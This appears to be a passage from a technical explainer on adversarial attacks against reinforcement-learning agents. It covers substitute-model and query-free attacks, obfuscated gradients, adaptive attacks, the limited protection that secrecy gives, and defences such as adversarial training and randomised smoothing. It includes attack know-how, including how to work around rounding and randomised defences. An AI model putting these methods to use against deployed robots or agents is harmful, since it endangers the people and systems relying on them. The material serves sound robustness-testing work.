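| Agent | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +ε | +ε | +ε | +ε |
| 2 | +ε | −ε | +ε | −ε |
| 3 | +ε | +ε | −ε | −ε |
| 4 | +ε | −ε | −ε | +ε |

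The patterns are perpendicular because multiplying any two rows column by column and adding the products gives zero. Each pattern also changes every input by the full budget.

The researchers compared both attacks with a whitebox attack, with a substitute trained to imitate the agents, and with the most damaging of several kinds of random noise. They used 22 tasks:

| Tasks | Misalign | Hadamard |
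|---|---|---|
| Foraging (10) | one of the two attacks matched or beat the imitator in 6 tasks | consistently beat noise |
| Warehouse robots (6) | close to the imitator in most tasks | consistently beat noise |
| StarCraft battles (6) | beat the imitator at many budgets in 5 tasks, and came close to the whitebox attack in 2 | barely beat noise in 3 tasks |

Noise is a demanding baseline because the researchers picked the most harmful kind for each budget. The whitebox attack is a less demanding baseline, since it only lowers the probability of each agent's best action and doesn't plan ahead.

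Perpendicular patterns may not be why the Hadamard attack succeeds. Random patterns of +ε and −ε are already nearly perpendicular when observations are long, which could explain the attack's poor results in StarCraft. But the attack beat noise in the warehouse tasks, where observations are about as long. Both attacks also need a team to confuse, so they don't work against a lone agent such as the Pong player.

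### Turning recordings of safe behaviour into an attack

The substitute-based attack by Fan and colleagues also needs no queries. It steers a single robot away from recorded safe behaviour. The table below shows the average safety cost per episode at ε = 0.10. The last column gives results for the same method using the target's gradients instead of the substitute's.

| Task | No attack | Uniform noise | Attack through the substitute | Same attack with the target's gradients |
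|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 1 | 39 | 97 | 101 |
| CarRun | 0 | 34 | 59 | 70 |
| DroneCircle | 0 | 12 | 43 | 69 |
| DroneRun | 0 | 129 | 66 | 267 |

On CarCircle, knowing the network would have added almost nothing. On DroneRun, the attack through the substitute did half as much damage as noise, while the same attack with the target's gradients did twice as much as noise. The poor result therefore came from the substitute's gradients, not the attack's objective. The figures come from 20 or 50 episodes each, so small differences may be due to chance.

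The researchers also tested the attack on a real wheeled robot on an indoor track. They altered the encoded camera image inside the robot's software, and counted unsafe steps and the steps lost when the robot left the track. Together these made up 9% of steps without an attack, 8% with random noise, 65% when the attack used the substitute, and 82% when it used the target's gradients. The substitute attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs. It therefore retained about 77% of the damage without access to the network. An attack that only tried to change the robot's action as much as possible retained about 34%, so a good objective made up for much of the missing knowledge of the network.

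The recordings can come from an agent other than the target. In 11 pairings of separately trained agents, attacks built from another agent's recordings typically did about as much damage as those built from the target's own. They beat random noise in 25 of 33 comparisons, compared with 19 for attacks built from the target's own recordings. Besides the 6,000 recorded steps, the attacker needs 12,000 steps in a matching environment where it can see the task's reward. That is less than a tenth of the real interaction SEBA used on its robots, though those robots worked from images and the simulated ones here worked from much shorter lists of measurements.

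## Judging a comparison, and how far secrecy protects

A robustness report usually gives an agent's return both without an attack and under one or more attacks. The return under attack depends on the tester's skill as well as on the agent, so a poor test can make any agent look safe. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on adversarial attacks, attributes slow progress even on small perturbations partly to evaluations that lacked rigour.

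### Seven checks

Someone who has to accept or reject a report can check these points in order:

1. Every attacker faces the same trained agent, with the same ε, the same norm and the same share of frames to alter.
2. The results include random noise of equal size.
3. They show the return as well as the share of actions that changed.
4. They cover enough episodes and random seeds.
5. They count each attacker's queries and steps of interaction, including those spent on training the attack.
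6. They list each attacker's access item by item.
7. No attacker does better than another who knows more.

Equal budgets can still mislead if they are too large. A Pong score can't fall below −21, so once the whitebox attack reaches that floor, raising ε helps only the blackbox attacker and makes knowing the network look useless. The tester should therefore try several budgets, including one at which the whitebox attack leaves the score above −21.

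The noise baseline matters because, as Zhao and colleagues found, large perturbations can do much the same damage whether or not a gradient is used to compute them. But an agent that withstands noise may still be vulnerable to optimised perturbations. Wang found that these almost disabled ordinary PPO agents, even though those agents resisted random perturbations about as well as adversarially trained ones did.

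A weak agent can also look robust, because an attack has little skill to destroy. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested agents on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They combined each agent's returns over a range of attack budgets and divided the result by its performance without an attack. A PPO agent scored 1.28 to 1.47 under three attacks, as if the attacks had helped it. But it had learned the game badly, with a best training average of 122.5 points, compared with 273.4 for the DQN agent. The researchers warn against reading its score as robustness.

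A reader needs the spread of the returns to judge whether an experiment ran enough episodes. When Sun and colleagues attacked the RoadRunner agent by raising the probability of its worst action, the average return was 5,765 and the standard deviation was 12,331. The standard error over their 1,000 episodes is therefore about 390. With ten episodes, a common number in attack papers, it would be about 3,900, or two thirds of the average.

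Running more episodes with one trained agent doesn't show how other agents would perform. One agent is enough if the report is about a particular agent that someone plans to use, but a claim about a training method needs several. Wang's averages cover 2,500 episodes, from five trained agents with ten environment seeds per agent and 50 episodes per seed. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs each attack for 1,000 episodes but, for each method, reports only the agent that did best under attack. Its figures show what a method can achieve, and a typical training run may do worse.

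The tester should measure the resources an attack uses but not set an artificial limit on them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. They also recommend listing the attacker's access item by item, and their list adds two details to the earlier table of access: whether a query returns scores or only the top choice, and whether the attacker knows the random numbers a system draws or only their distribution.

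### When the blackbox attack wins

An attacker with the target's parameters can always ignore them and run a blackbox attack. The best whitebox attack must therefore do at least as much damage as the best blackbox attack with the same budget and the same control over the input. If a blackbox attack does more damage in a test, either chance explains the difference or the tester used a poor whitebox attack.

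In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, PA-AD left a PPO agent on Pong with −10.1 points when it had full access, but −15.7 when it used a substitute. The gap is about 4.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Whitebox FGSM left the same agent with −19.6, which again suggests that PA-AD was poorly trained or that the two attacks had different set-ups.

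A short-sighted objective can have the same effect. It helps explain why SEBA, which doesn't use gradients, hurt the robots' performance more than PGD, which does. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related weakness in attacks on agents that sample actions from a learned distribution. An attack that targets one sampled action may make that action less likely while barely changing the rest of the distribution. The paper's attack computes its gradient from the whole distribution.

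The whitebox attack may also fail because the target's gradients are useless, even though the target is vulnerable. Suppose the Pong agent rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels before passing the image to its network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and FGSM makes no change. The agent looks immune, but a change that pushes a pixel across a rounding boundary still alters the network's input by a whole grey level.

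Athalye and colleagues call these obfuscated gradients and show how to work around them. The attacker runs the real system, including the rounding, on the forward pass, but treats the rounding as if it returned its input unchanged on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still useful over many steps. Huang and colleagues use a softmax to get around a similar problem at the network's output.

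One of the defences they broke, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers combined this with adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs) and reported 80% accuracy on small photographs under a whitebox attack. Perturbations computed on a different network cut the accuracy to 67%, which should have been a warning that the whitebox attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy to 30% by replacing the encoding with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Adversarial training alone had kept 47%, so the encoding had made the classifier easier to attack.

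They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partially. Besides a blackbox attack that beats a whitebox one, they list four other warning signs:

- A single gradient step does more damage than repeated steps.
- Random search finds harmful perturbations where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget does no more damage.
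- An unlimited budget doesn't lead to complete success.

An attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the agent's whole screen with whichever picture triggers the move they want. The Pong agent's score should then fall to about −21, so a score well above that suggests a faulty attack.

Mohan and colleagues' results show the first sign. FGSM reduced the DQN agent's normalised score on LunarLander to 0.79, while ten-step PGD reduced it only to 0.85. They take this to mean that one step is enough to change the agent's decisions, but PGD's small step size may also explain the result. Each step was a tenth of ε, so without a random start, an input value could change by the full ε only if its gradient kept the same sign for all ten steps. Larger steps might have made PGD the stronger attack.

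The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs don't cover every case. The paper focuses particularly on defences that add random noise inside the network.

### Tuning the attack to the defence

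An attacker designs an adaptive attack after learning exactly how the defence works. Researchers now expect defences to be tested this way, but many carry out the test poorly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the paper concludes that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

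The same applies to learned attacks on agents. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that attack settings that work well against one defence often fail against others. Reusing settings tuned on an undefended agent may therefore overstate the benefit of a defence. *A Unified and Constrained View* trained 2,328 attackers for each method and environment: 1,296 using PA-AD, 600 using the learned adversary without gradients and 432 using Robust Sarsa. Earlier studies used fewer, such as 30, 50 or 216. With so many attackers, the lowest average return will partly reflect chance, so a careful tester would rerun the strongest few on new episodes.

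Averaging over attacks can hide a serious weakness. Sun and colleagues tested two robustly trained agents on the two-legged Walker. The agent trained to keep its actions steady under perturbation had a higher average over random noise and four attacks than the agent trained against a learned adversary (3,259 to 3,178), but a lower worst result (1,042 to 1,224). *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* recommends concentrating on the strongest attacks when even rare failures are unacceptable, and allows a less strict measure otherwise.

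The strongest attack also varies between agents. PA-AD did the most damage to both Walker agents. But on Hopper, an agent trained against PA-AD scored 2,521 under that attack and 1,529 under the older learned adversary, so a tester who used only PA-AD would have missed the lower score.

Mohan and colleagues' library computes the attack's perturbation before applying the defence, so the perturbation isn't adapted to the defence. Averaging the last three observations raised a SAC agent's normalised score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75, but an attacker who knew about the averaging might have undone that gain. Some defences lowered scores more than the attacks did. In a driving task, another SAC agent scored 1.00 under FGSM without a defence and 0.15 with a detector that replaced suspicious observations.

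### A defended Pong agent

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* shows how misleading a weak attack can be. The table lists Pong returns for DQN agents with four defences. The second is Zhang and colleagues' steady-action training, and the last two process the image before the agent receives it.

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 17.9 | 16.1 | −4.7 | −10.2 |
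| Steady-action training | 18.9 | 17.4 | −1.4 | −8.2 |
| Median filter | 18.2 | 17.7 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| Reconstruction by a diffusion model | 19.5 | 18.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 |

A tester who used only FGSM would have approved all four agents. The adversarially trained agent loses less than 2 points to FGSM, but 23 to PA-AD and 28 to AAT. The filter and the reconstruction look best, but those results are too favourable if the attacker didn't account for them when computing the perturbation.

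The paper doesn't specify whether the attacks on its two training defences were whitebox or used a substitute, so readers can't tell how much the defences helped. An undefended DQN agent lost 40 points to FGSM with whitebox access but only 1.5 through a substitute. Adversarial training therefore removed nearly all of FGSM's effect if the attacks on the defended agents were whitebox, but achieved nothing against it if they used a substitute, because FGSM was already harmless.

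### A sample report

The same paper's figures for the undefended Pong agent can fill in a sample report:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | DQN agent with two convolutional layers and 256 units; return of 19.8 without an attack |
| Budget and norm | ℓ2 norm up to 1.5 for AAT, or about 0.009 per input if spread evenly; unclear for the other attacks |
| Attack frequency | every frame |
| Random noise | missing |
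| Changed actions | missing |
| Repetitions | 10 runs per result; number of trained agents unclear |
| Interaction | 40,000 recorded games for AAT; unclear for PA-AD |
| Whitebox access | architecture, parameters, training algorithm, environment |
| Blackbox access | environment only; the substitute is an A2C agent with a different architecture |

| Attack | Return, whitebox | Return, through a substitute | Retained damage |
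|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −20.3 | 18.4 | 4% |
| PA-AD | −21.0 | −10.3 | 74% |
| AAT | −21.0 | −18.3 | 94% |

A reader can accept that this agent is not robust, despite the gaps in the report, because it loses nearly every point. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack shows a weakness, whereas a claim of robustness must hold against every attack. The gaps would therefore be serious if the agent had done well.

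The results also show that hiding the parameters, architecture and training algorithm didn't protect the agent from an attacker who could practise in the same game. A reader who saw only the FGSM results would have concluded instead that secrecy removes 96% of the damage.

The report doesn't support a ranking of the three attacks, because their budgets may differ. It also can't show how the agent would cope with smaller perturbations, because all three whitebox results are at or near the lowest possible result. Neither the report nor the Breakout comparison makes clear how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker.

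### The case against relying on secrecy

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Keeping a network's parameters secret protects it less than keeping a key secret protects a cipher, because a substitute network with quite different parameters can do 94% of the damage, while a wrong key is useless to a codebreaker. The owner of a cipher can also replace a stolen key in moments, but replacing a network means training it again, and the new one may well have the same weakness.

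Parameters are also hard to keep secret once a product is on sale. Every robot that runs its own policy contains a copy of them, and attackers can read architectures and sometimes parameters from a processor's physical signals, as earlier sections described. If the developer started from a public model, part of what they want to hide is already public, which is how Pang and colleagues' attacker could prepare a patch without access to the robot's policy. NIST warns that growing reliance on pretrained models makes organisations more vulnerable to attack.

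Some attacks hardly depend on the target's parameters. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Korkmaz found in 2023 that even leading robust Atari agents were sensitive to certain directions of perturbation that don't depend on the policy. Real attackers may not use gradients. NIST describes a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

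Athalye and colleagues recommend that any convincing test assume an attacker who can query the system and knows at least its architecture and training algorithm. Under that standard, a developer may still assume that the parameters are secret, but not the architecture.

### What secrecy still buys

Secrecy makes some attacks weaker. FGSM computed on a substitute model barely affected the Pong agent, and a patch made on PaliGemma did no more damage to OpenVLA than a random one. Attackers can regain some of the lost effect with better methods or several substitutes, but that takes time and skill, so secrecy is most useful against attackers who have little of either.

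Secrecy can also force an attacker to make queries that the owner might notice. NIST reports that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to mislead a classifier. If an agent makes 15 decisions a second, an attacker who needed close to 1,000 queries for each frame would have to send nearly 15,000 a second, which an online service could easily detect or limit. But the owner can't see queries to a copy of the agent on the attacker's own computer, and an attacker who only records the agent sends no queries.

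A defender can also try to mislead an attacker's search. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) targets query attacks that use a model's scores to improve a perturbation step by step. The paper also tests the defence against an attacker who sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end. Even in that worst case, it did as well as the best earlier defence. An agent that reveals only its actions already withholds the scores these attacks need, although SEBA succeeded without them.

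Keeping the parameters private is worthwhile because it takes the developer little effort. But it is hard to predict how long they will stay secret or how good the attacker's substitute will be, so the developer shouldn't count secrecy as part of the agent's robustness.

### Varied and randomised policies

A company could train a separate policy for each robot, so that an attacker who copied one wouldn't have the parameters of the rest. Kalra and colleagues' results suggest this would help in some tasks but not others. Against the plain network, an attack built on a separately trained copy did far less damage than a whitebox attack in the cube-lifting task, but almost as much in the soda-can task.

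Another option is to randomise the agent while it runs. Suppose the Pong agent adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every input. Every weight in the worked example is 0.01 or −0.01, so the noise mostly cancels out, and the margin of 0.1 varies with a standard deviation of only about 0.017. FGSM with ε = 0.001 lowers the margin to −0.182, nearly 11 standard deviations below zero, so the agent still makes the wrong move practically every time. Noise eleven times as strong would restore the right move in about 16% of attacked cases, but the agent would also make the wrong move 29% of the time without any attack.

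Mohan and colleagues tested noise of that smaller size on real agents. It lowered the DQN agent's normalised score on LunarLander under FGSM from 0.79 to 0.73, and the SAC agent's under PGD from 0.59 to 0.56.

An attacker doesn't need to know the random numbers a defence uses, because they can average the gradient over many draws. Athalye and colleagues used this method to reduce a classifier's accuracy to zero, even though it randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers had called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack had left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough against another defence, which randomly switched off parts of the network.

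Randomised smoothing uses noise more carefully. The system runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which allows a proof that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 size can change that answer. According to *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), researchers have applied smoothing to agents, but a 2024 study corrected an overestimate of the robustness that smoothing gave. The same paper describes a defence that keeps a family of policies, none of which beats another in every case, and adapts its choice among them during use. A tester should assume that the attacker knows the whole family and the rule for choosing.

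### Robust training and the level to test against

Robust training is meant to remove the weakness instead of hiding it, but it often lowers performance when there is no attack. Sun and colleagues' results for HalfCheetah show this trade-off. The last column gives the lowest return under any attack in their comparison.

| Agent | No attack | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7,117 | −660 |
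| Steady-action training | 3,632 | 2,512 |
| Training against a learned adversary | 6,157 | 2,576 |

Steady-action training reduced the ordinary return by nearly half. Training against a learned adversary reduced it by only 13% and did slightly better in the worst case, though an attack could still cut that agent's return by more than half.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to reduce this drawback. A training attack of fixed strength can be too strong for the agent to learn much, or too weak to teach it much about resisting attacks. The method uses a critic to vary the strength so that the agent can still obtain a chosen part of the reward. At intermediate settings, its agents were robust to a wide range of perturbation sizes and kept their normal performance. They did better than agents trained with attacks of fixed or randomly chosen strength.

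NIST names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three kinds of defence that have proved resilient. Adversarial training and smoothing tend to reduce accuracy, and formal verification takes a lot of computation. Where a proof is possible, as it was for one of Zhang and colleagues' Pong agents, secrecy no longer matters.

Without such a proof, the designer should test against an attacker who has the parameters, knows every defence and has time to tune the attack. The designer should also run blackbox attacks, because if one does more damage than the whitebox attack, the whitebox test was faulty. An outside tester who can't get the parameters should at least be given the architecture, the training algorithm and unlimited queries.

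A second test that gives the attacker realistic access can then help the designer decide which weaknesses to fix first. This test should also limit what the attacker can change. In the traffic study by Saleh and colleagues, what the attacker could change mattered far more than knowledge of the network.
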